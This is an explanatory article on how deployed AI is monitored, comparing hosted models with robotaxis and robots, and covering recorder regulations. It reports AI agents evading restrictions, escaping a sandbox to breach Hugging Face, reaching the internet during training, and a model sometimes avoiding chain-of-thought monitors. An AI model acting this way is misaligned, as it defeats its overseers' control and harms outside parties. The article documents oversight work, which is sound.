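# Monitoring AI in robots, vehicles and other physical machines

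## How online AI systems are monitored

Monitoring an AI system means measuring or observing it, continuously or at intervals, after its operator has put it into use. Developers also test systems before release, under conditions they control, but models do not always behave the same way in use. Much of the published work on monitoring concerns hosted AI. Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on their provider's servers, and people reach them over a network. Physical AI systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots, sense the physical world and act on it through motors or other actuators.

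Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's own machines, where the provider can log, scan and refuse it. The record of online monitoring from 2026 is still more mixed than this access would suggest. A robot may work for hours with no connection to anyone, so physical machines seem likely to get less monitoring than online systems, but whether they do depends partly on how well online monitoring works.

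Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted monitoring into six categories after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their survey in March as AI 800-4. The categories are:

- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system goes on working as intended, including whether its performance drifts over time.
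- Operational monitoring measures the infrastructure underneath, for example whether the service stays up and responds consistently.
- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, and whether people get good output that they can make sense of.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse, and for deceptive behaviour by the model itself.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines.
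- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide downstream effects, such as effects on human well-being.

The survey focuses on generative AI and mostly records practitioners' opinions, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for showing what works. The practitioners were not especially confident. They described a lack of standards to monitor against, and one said it was unclear what the plan is after a monitor detects an anomaly. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year are mostly about security monitoring, and are detailed enough to follow a request through the system.

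### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text, to repair a program. The provider first needs to know whose account the request comes from. OpenAI can disable an account if its holder does not complete a requested identity check, and Anthropic can disable one created in an unsupported region, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide to account suspensions. This kind of identity check is a blocking check, which an action must pass before it goes ahead.

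The next checks are classifiers, usually small models that label text as acceptable or suspect. An input classifier scores the request and an output classifier scores the reply. Each is a blocking check only if the provider holds the text back until the score arrives. Scoring a reply that the user can already see counts as review. Agents also take actions, which need a further check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a common design in which the system blocks disallowed actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones.

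The provider's servers keep a log, which can hold the prompt, the reply, each tool call (such as a command the agent ran or a file it opened) and the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a reasoning model generates before it answers. Logging does not block anything, but every later step depends on it. Logs can be incomplete even on a provider's own servers. Participants in the NIST workshops described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, and one paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed notes that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant.

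OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer automated system for reviewing the company's internal traffic. Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving a user or acting without authorisation. The first layer consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that detect patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and it also sends on a random 5% of the activity they clear in case they missed something, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*. In the second layer, another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the history and may run code in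 an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains.

Internal coding traffic and training runs for the most advanced models go directly to the reviewer without passing through the probes. The reviewer reads them after the agent has acted, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory.

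A person gets involved only near the end of the monitoring process. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been cut off from it. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The training run was still under way, so the review could still make a difference.

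The provider can then block further actions, suspend the account, or withdraw the model and return to an earlier version (a rollback). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, they used what they learned to strengthen safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

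*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a faster way to stop research systems that OpenAI built in November. Each job carries an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the server running the model checks with a central service called Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a monitor ordering a job to stop, the servers begin refusing its requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the servers refuse every request, a design that engineers call fail-closed. A monitor's review of one action can therefore block the job's next action, but the system cannot undo the action already taken.

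These measures sometimes penalize the wrong people. A security researcher who posts as log4j reported in October that OpenAI had disabled the researcher's account for "cyber abuse" after the researcher posted about taking administrator control of a Samsung television. OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity led to the flag, Kiến Thức reports. An OpenAI engineer said nobody should lose an account merely for reverse-engineering a device and called the blocks largely accidental, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*.

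### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

The main measured case is OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use. In "How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment", published in March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the remainder came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that received everything the agent saw and did in each session, along with its chain of thought. Human reviewers received higher-severity cases within 30 minutes.

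SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported five months of results from OpenAI's monitoring system. The system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, each the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels.

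Taken at face value, that is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. However, the alert rate is little help in estimating how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. Agreement with employees' reports is a fairly weak test, since employees report what they happen to notice. A model might also be too lenient when monitoring a copy of itself. To partly address this, OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, on each trajectory.

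More important, these are OpenAI's own internal figures, and an outside check was less favourable. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, tested the system between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That is roughly a hundred times the gap in the March account, though for a later period, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. The 30-minute figure also looks out of date. Diario TI reports that by late October, alerts to human responders were off for internal coding traffic and ran only in working hours for everything else except frontier training.

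Anthropic has published fewer numbers. It reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, using weaker models than the ones being monitored, and does not say what percentage it covers. It reviews part of the traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and that part included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Better evidence may come from outside assessors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them and promised access that includes its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, METR, will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Until the assessors' reports appear, the 99.9% figure is best read as what OpenAI believed its coverage was in March.

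### From single actions to whole trajectories

The March monitor had the full context of a session but reviewed it after the fact. Many of the controls that could stop an agent mid-task checked only one action at a time. That was acceptable while agents gave up at the first obstacle. Then OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods, and this model often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. After an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted its results on GitHub.

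OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that every step in a run can look acceptable while the full sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. In coding work, opening a file, contacting a server and uploading a result may each be routine. Whether they amount to a violation together depends on what the user asked for hours earlier, and a check limited to the latest command doesn't include that request.

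The company paused the model, wrote new tests from the failures it had observed, and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the agent's trajectory as it grows. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a constraint, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and decides whether the work continues. The monitor falls between a blocking check, which approves each action in advance, and a review after the fact, because it can interrupt a harmful series of actions before it is complete.

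There is little published evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards work. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, it published no rates, and a model does not always repeat its behavior when a situation is replayed. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

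The most serious failure of that summer occurred because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for a set of internal cybersecurity evaluations. In July, agents in one of these evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors running, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools.

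### Studying conversations in aggregate

Broad monitoring reduces the privacy of users, whose conversations may include things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could review system logs and still preserve privacy.

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, was an early system for monitoring online AI. It uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can study patterns across many users without reading individual chats. Rao and colleagues cite both its use and its limits. Clio's designers acknowledged a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which analysts learn more from finer detail but are more likely to expose someone. Clio could not establish what a user intended by a request, and patterns among one company's users may not hold for another's.

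OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a different use of stored conversations. The company de-identifies them, has different models continue from the same point and compares how the models behave. For agents, a separate model simulates the tools' responses using a snapshot of the code and a record of earlier tool calls. This helps to compare models on realistic work, but it cannot find a particular person who is misusing a model, because for that the provider needs to know whose conversation it is. De-identification also doesn't fully protect users, since timestamps and details of activity may let a third party work out who they were. This risk is greater when the record consists of faces and voices from a robot's sensors.

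### Where online monitoring falls short

The monitoring described so far depends on requests passing through the provider's servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it locally, where the developer has no log to read and no account to suspend. "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract," one participant told NIST. IBTimes UK reports that Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into the restrictions on commercial assistants, used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank. His purpose was benign, but a hostile user could have done the same kind of work without a provider seeing it. This suggests that the important distinction is whether a model runs on a provider's servers or elsewhere, and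 a robot that carries its model on board is out of the provider's view for the same reason as a laptop running one locally.

Delays in review also matter. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart on its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic. That could be soon enough to catch a breach that unfolds over a day or more, but it is far too slow for a car in traffic. Faster review could eventually allow checks before an action instead of after it, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, but review takes a lot of computing power even at present speeds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that extending misalignment monitoring to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools came at "significant compute cost".

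Much of this review relies on the chain of thought, and this is where its limits seem most likely to grow. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and measured it with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that had only actions and final outputs. Training at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much, though the researchers warned that larger runs might.

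Nine months later OpenAI reported a decline. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these tests were adversarial and that it found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. The model's design may add to the problem. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique, recurrent depth, that leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first press report of the technique had caused undue alarm.

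OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and presents this as better alignment. That may well be correct, but a model could also receive fewer flags for the same conduct if it wrote down less of what would incriminate it. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of better alignment than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI sees the results as a reason to develop audits that do not depend on a model's chain of thought.

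## Why physical machines are harder to monitor

Many controls on hosted AI depend on four things a provider can do with software. It can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake should have no effect outside. It can try an action on a copy of the system first (a dry run), roll back a faulty version, and read the logs. In 2026, writers on AI safety forums argued that these tools provide guarantees online but only estimates in the physical world.

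Dry runs, logs and rollback work less well for robots than for databases. A developer can copy a database exactly, so a dry run on the copy shows what the same action would do to the original. A robot developer can only simulate a kitchen, and the simulated floor may have more grip than the real one, so a robot that carries a kettle safely in simulation may still slip in the real kitchen. In place of a log, the developer has sensor readings, which are only as good as the sensors. Rolling back the robot's software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken.

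Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of Convergent Robotics, a physical AI safety lab, argue that robots are harder to shut down or reconfigure than a hosted model, which its provider can withdraw centrally. Someone may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to reach a whole fleet, and those visits limit how quickly a problem can be fixed. A permanent network connection to every robot would speed this up, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise serious privacy concerns.

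The online tools don't seem reliable enough to be called a guarantee. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox in July, its monitors missed some of the traffic they were meant to cover, and no rollback could undo the breach of Hugging Face. But a narrower version of the argument holds up. Many of those failures came from faults that engineers could find and fix, while a simulated kitchen remains an approximation even when everyone has done their job well.

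### How long a check can take

A hosted agent can wait for approval for as long as its provider likes, because the files it would edit will mostly stay the same. A car in traffic keeps moving while someone reviews its next action, and so does everything around it. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) during checks of different lengths. The distances and the examples in the first two rows are illustrative. The other delays come from OpenAI's systems for hosted models, which were not designed for driving.

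| Delay | Example | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | A fast automated check | 2.8 m |
| 2 seconds | A slow automated check, or a quick person | 28 m |
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's central stop for research jobs | about 490 m |
| 18 minutes | Start of human review after the September breach | 15 km |
| 30 minutes | Longest gap OpenAI is aiming for between checks | 25 km |

The car also needs room to brake. If it slows at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable assumption for hard braking on a dry road, its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice that rate, or about 13.8 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, everything that has to happen before the brakes take hold must fit into the remaining 11.2 metres, which the car covers in 0.8 seconds. A 200-millisecond check fits within that time, but a two-second check is too slow. A review that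 ends 30 minutes later is too late to help this pedestrian, though it may help the developer correct the software before another trip.

Slower machines leave more time to intervene. A robot arm that moves at a quarter of a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in 200 milliseconds and half a metre in two seconds, so a person standing beside it might be able to stop it. For anything much faster, the check probably has to run on the machine. Alt and colleagues expect at least part of a robot's AI to run in a fast control loop, which repeatedly senses and acts. They conclude that monitoring methods must become much more efficient to keep up.

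### Irreversible harm and unsafe stops

A late check matters less when someone can repair the damage. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a paper in *Science Robotics* by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Vijay Kumar, one of the researchers, said that online guardrails are "simply not sufficient" for actions that involve momentum and irreversible effects.

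Harmful movements can also look the same as harmless ones. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A monitor that checks only the movement would approve both. It also needs information about what is in the room, and sometimes a prediction of what will happen next. Alt and colleagues mention a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The handover could be gentle and the robot might touch nobody, so a monitor that measures force and distance would not detect the danger. They argue that existing robot safety standards cover only harm that occurs immediately on impact.

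The usual response to an alert in an online system is to stop the system, but stopping a physical machine can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan keeps holding it. Engineers therefore have to define a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a machine should reach when it cannot safely continue. The right condition depends on where the machine is.

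An outage in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026 illustrates this. More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The doors did open, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

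Police attributed the halt to a system failure without giving details. According to TechNode (2026), analysts suspected that a cloud communication or software problem had triggered a "safe stop" function, which may not have allowed for so many cars stopping at once. Investigators had not established the cause in early April, but the analysts' guess suggests a problem with copying online designs. The fail-closed design of OpenAI's Control Room suits research jobs, but a car built on the same principle would stop wherever it was when it lost its connection.

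### What a machine's log can show

A physical machine's log records what the machine perceived, which may be false or incomplete. In May 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recognised a police officer's hand signal to stop at a junction and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on the recall that followed. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view.

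A list of the objects the car detected in its last moments at the line might not have included the officer, and a reader could conclude that the junction was clear. Camera footage would be more useful because it would show the earlier signal and the vehicles that blocked the view, but it too would show only what the cameras could see. A monitor that relies on the car's detections misses whatever the car misses. Alt and colleagues see this as a general difficulty, since any automated check on the physical world first needs software to interpret the scene, and that software can be wrong.

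Other failures happen when the perception is correct. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. An accurate log of the event would include the flood, but to find out why the car continued, an investigator would also need some record of how the software made its choice.

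That kind of record is often missing from the newest robots, which may have no chain of thought for a monitor to read. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into numbers that control the robot's motors. Alt and colleagues point to π0.5, a robot model whose low-level movements come from a separate component that, unlike a language model, doesn't work by predicting the next token. A monitor can read the motor numbers, but they don't include a reason for the movement. Some robots also generate a plan in words, which gives a monitor more information, but the plan may leave out important details, such as who is reaching for a knife the robot plans to hand over.

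### One fault across a fleet

Cars that run the same software share its faults. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how its automated driving system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The system already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, the system could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles, with an estimated 100% affected. That percentage means every car ran software capable of the error, though most may never have made it.

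Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, six to eight weeks after the first case. In the meantime, Waymo received 12 citations. It reported no collisions from the fault.

A fleet makes a rare fault easier to notice and more harmful. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 km. One car driving 200 km a day would take about 500 days to show it. A fleet of 3,000 such cars covers 600,000 km a day, so its operator could expect six cases on the first day. Something similar happened on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's safety committee met the next day, and the company then restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report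 26E035* (2026). Waymo updated the software on 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June.

Sometimes a fleet of cars causes a problem even though no single car has a fault that a monitor could find. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than a third of San Francisco at one point, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, which is the standard procedure. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that this works in isolated cases, but the scale of the outage led to gridlock at many major junctions. Waymo, which had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, suspended its service. Someone watching one car would have seen it follow the rule. The problem was visible only across the fleet, much as a coding agent's misconduct may be visible only across a whole run.

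Hosted models share faults too, because a bad update reaches every user at once. But a provider can usually withdraw the update without stranding anyone in traffic, as disabling a fleet of vehicles could.

### The case that physical machines are monitored well

Robotaxis may be among the most closely monitored AI systems in use. Each of Waymo's Jaguars has cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) covering its full surroundings. Waymo owns every car and knows which software each one runs, so it could tell the regulator exactly how many had a given fault. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight language model this way. Much older kinds of machines also have recorders, including the flight recorders in airliners and the event data recorders in many ordinary cars, which briefly record motion and controls around a crash. Aviation regulators also certify airliners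 before they carry passengers.

Companies can also intervene quickly. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo placed interim restrictions on all 3,791 affected vehicles by changing their maps and adding weather-related controls. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Although the car must still make half-second decisions itself, the restrictions show that a slow check can prevent harm if it applies to a decision someone can make in advance, such as whether to use a road that may flood.

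Physical limits also contain some of the harm. A robot can be in only one place at a time, and its motors have limited force. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that most robot tasks involving contact currently require a safety fence or similar equipment, and a fence works whatever the model inside the robot does. A fence is of little use in a home, where a robot is supposed to work around people and hand them things.

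More people also witness what a machine does in the street than what a chatbot does in a private session. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more school-bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo must explain safety defects to the regulator in dated public filings. By contrast, much of what is known about online monitoring comes from accounts that companies chose to publish, and local use of open-weight models may go unmonitored.

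This case is convincing on detecting problems, at least for robotaxis, but weaker on correcting them. Waymo had detailed information about its cars throughout, yet its repairs did not last. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus update had failed, and most of the violations in question took place after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The freeway problem also returned in a similar form. Tiền Phong reports eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important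 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the resulting recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

### How monitoring differs between machines

Waymo is also an unusually favourable example. Alt and colleagues consider autonomous vehicles the branch of physical AI with the best-established safety practice. They note that this practice centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most other physical tasks require contact. The position paper *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* argues that existing policies for self-driving cars and industrial robots cannot manage the full range of risks from AI in physical machines.

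How easily a machine can be monitored depends largely on who controls it once it is in use. A robotaxi company keeps its cars and their data, but the maker of a home robot sells it to someone who may disconnect it from the internet. The robotaxi entries below draw on Waymo's record. The others describe common arrangements, and individual products differ.

| Machine | What it records | Who sees the record | How fast anyone can act |
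|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Surroundings, movement and software state, in detail | The operator; regulators see part of it through filings | The car in a fraction of a second; the operator within a day for restrictions, or weeks for software fixes |
| Consumer car | A short record around a crash; connected models may send more | Investigators after a crash; the maker, if the car sends data | An attentive driver within seconds; the maker in days to months |
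| Drone | Flight path and motor state, often video | The pilot; the maker, if the pilot shares the data | The pilot within seconds, while the radio link holds |
| Factory robot | Joint positions, faults and stops, usually little video | The factory and its maintenance contractor | Fence sensors in a fraction of a second; a worker at the stop button within seconds |
| Home robot | Often video, sound and a map of the home; makers differ in what they keep | The owner; the maker, if the robot is connected | A person in the room within seconds; the maker only while the robot is online |

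## What machines must record on board

Most of the machines in the table above keep some record of what they do. Whether that record can explain an accident depends on what the maker chose to include, and the law sets a minimum for only some machines.

### What a useful log contains

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review led by Xinyu Yang and Tianxing Chen, says a robot's log should identify the system and model versions, the hardware configuration and the task. The log should also record, with synchronised times, the relevant observations, the actions the model proposed, the actions the robot carried out, any authorisation or human intervention, and the outcome.

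The invented log below follows that list. In it, a warehouse robot arm is moving a crate from a shelf to a conveyor when the crate falls.

| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00.00 | Versions and hardware | Model 4.2, motor controller 1.9, suction gripper B (new that morning) |
| 14:02:00.01 | Task | Move crate 118 to the conveyor |
| 14:02:03.20 | Observation | Estimated weight from camera: 6 kg |
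| 14:02:03.35 | Proposed action | Lift at 0.5 m/s |
| 14:02:03.36 | Authorisation | Approved, load under 8 kg |
| 14:02:03.40 | Executed action | Lift at 0.5 m/s |
| 14:02:04.00 | Observation | Gripper suction starts to fall |
| 14:02:04.15 | Intervention | Worker presses pause, arm brakes |
| 14:02:04.40 | Outcome | Crate falls, nobody hurt |

The task entry identifies the crate, so investigators can weigh it. If it weighs 11 kg, the camera-based estimate was far too low, and a lifting speed suited to a 6 kg crate may have been too fast. The motor controller probably wasn't at fault, because the executed action matches the proposed action. If the arm had lifted at 0.8 m/s instead, investigators would check the controller first.

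The authorisation entry also shows that the check approved the lift because it used the same estimate as the model, so it could not catch the error. The hardware entry matters because engineers may have set the 8 kg limit for the old gripper. They can use the version numbers to find every other robot with the same combination of parts and software.

The log shows that suction began to drop 0.15 seconds before the worker pressed pause, so the arm's braking cannot have started the failure. If the gripper had used its own clock, and that clock had been 0.3 seconds fast, the log would have put the loss of suction at 14:02:04.30, after the pause. The worker would then have appeared to shake the crate loose by pausing the arm.

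In real accidents, too, the cause often occurs several steps before the visible error. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The taxi's perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planning software then began to pull the car over when it should have stayed still. A record of only the car's movement would show an ordinary pull-over. To find the error, an investigator also needs to know how the perception software classified the situation.

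*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logging accidents and also events that can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. These include near misses, repeated retries, unexpected stops and "unsafe successes", where the robot finishes the task but breaks a safety rule on the way. Transfers of control also need their own entries, which should show who or what had control, when that changed, and whether the person taking over actually did so. If they did not, each side may have expected the other to act.

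Even the full log above does not show why the estimate was 6 kg. For a learned model, the best way to find out is probably to rerun the same version on the same image, then change parts of the image and see which changes alter the estimate. That requires the recorder to have kept the image, and may also require details few people would think to store, such as the camera's exact position and the random seed (the starting number for any randomness in the software).

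Images take up far more space than the other entries. One camera recording at 8 megabits per second fills 3.6 gigabytes an hour, so a machine with several cameras may keep full video only for a short time around an event. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as an event.

### Event data recorders in cars

Event data recorders in ordinary cars record crashes. In the United States, the regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets out what they must store. NHTSA introduced it in 2006 to standardise devices that carmakers were already installing voluntarily. It still applies only to light vehicles that have a recorder. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, told NHTSA that more than 99% of vehicles have one.

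The recorder continually overwrites a temporary memory. When an impact exceeds a set threshold, or an airbag or similar restraint fires, the recorder copies the last few seconds into permanent memory. The required pre-crash data are the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. For the impact, the recorder stores the change in speed 100 times a second, along with the state of the driver's seat belt and the timing of the front airbags. Data on steering, anti-lock braking and stability control appear only if the manufacturer already stores them for later download.

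Under the original rule, the pre-crash record covered five seconds at two samples per second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended it to 20 seconds at ten samples per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between samples under the old standard and 1.4 metres under the new one. NHTSA's research found that five seconds captured less than 1% of the total time of intersection events, while 20 seconds could capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection. The extra time can show a driver rolling through a stop sign well before the impact. Faster sampling helps record brief actions, such as a driver hitting the wrong pedal, that could otherwise fall between two samples.

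Carmakers were supposed to provide the longer record from September 2027. They objected that it needed more permanent memory and larger capacitors, which supply the power to save the data if a crash cuts the car's electricity. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, gave them more time. The longer record becomes compulsory for 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built from 1 September 2028. The share rises by 25 percentage points each year and reaches 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in several stages have until 2033.

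Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety opposed the delay and argued that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but that figure leaves out the disruption of redesigning a model midway through production. NHTSA had another reason to agree to the delay, because an industry group had warned that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off until they could redesign them. This would have been legal because the rule applies only to vehicles that have a recorder.

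The bigger limitation for automated cars is that the rule does not require the recorder to store camera images, the objects the car detected, the version of its driving software, or even whether a person or the automated system was driving. If an automated car brakes late, the recorder can show the speed and the moment of braking, but an investigator cannot tell from these data whether the software failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and misjudged its path.

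The trigger also misses many failures of automated driving. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes without crashing, so this kind of recorder would probably have saved nothing. A light collision with a pedestrian may also change the car's speed too little to reach the threshold. Waymo could investigate its failures because it keeps much more detailed records than Part 563 requires.

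### Recording who was driving

UN Regulation 157 requires a different recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car in its lane while a person behind the wheel stays available to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). Amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

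In 2022, the UN's vehicle experts clarified that the recorder is mainly meant to help monitor safety performance and to show when the automated system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. They accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability, but did not treat that as the goal.

This recorder stores a list of events rather than a continuous trace. The regulation's text, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires an entry when:

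- the system switches on or off, including whether the driver used the off control, steered, braked or accelerated;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with a reason such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an absent driver;
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as bringing the car to a stop because the driver has not responded;
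- the car detects a collision, or its event data recorder is triggered;
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure;
- the system aborts a lane change.

A vehicle needs to record the start and end of an ordinary lane change only if something more serious soon follows, such as a collision within 30 seconds.

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where there is one, the date and the time. The software version installed at that moment must also be identifiable, which the American rule doesn't require. The time is given to the second and may be wrong by up to one second either way. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in a second, so the clock time alone may not show exactly where a driver took over. When several events share a time stamp, the record must show their order.

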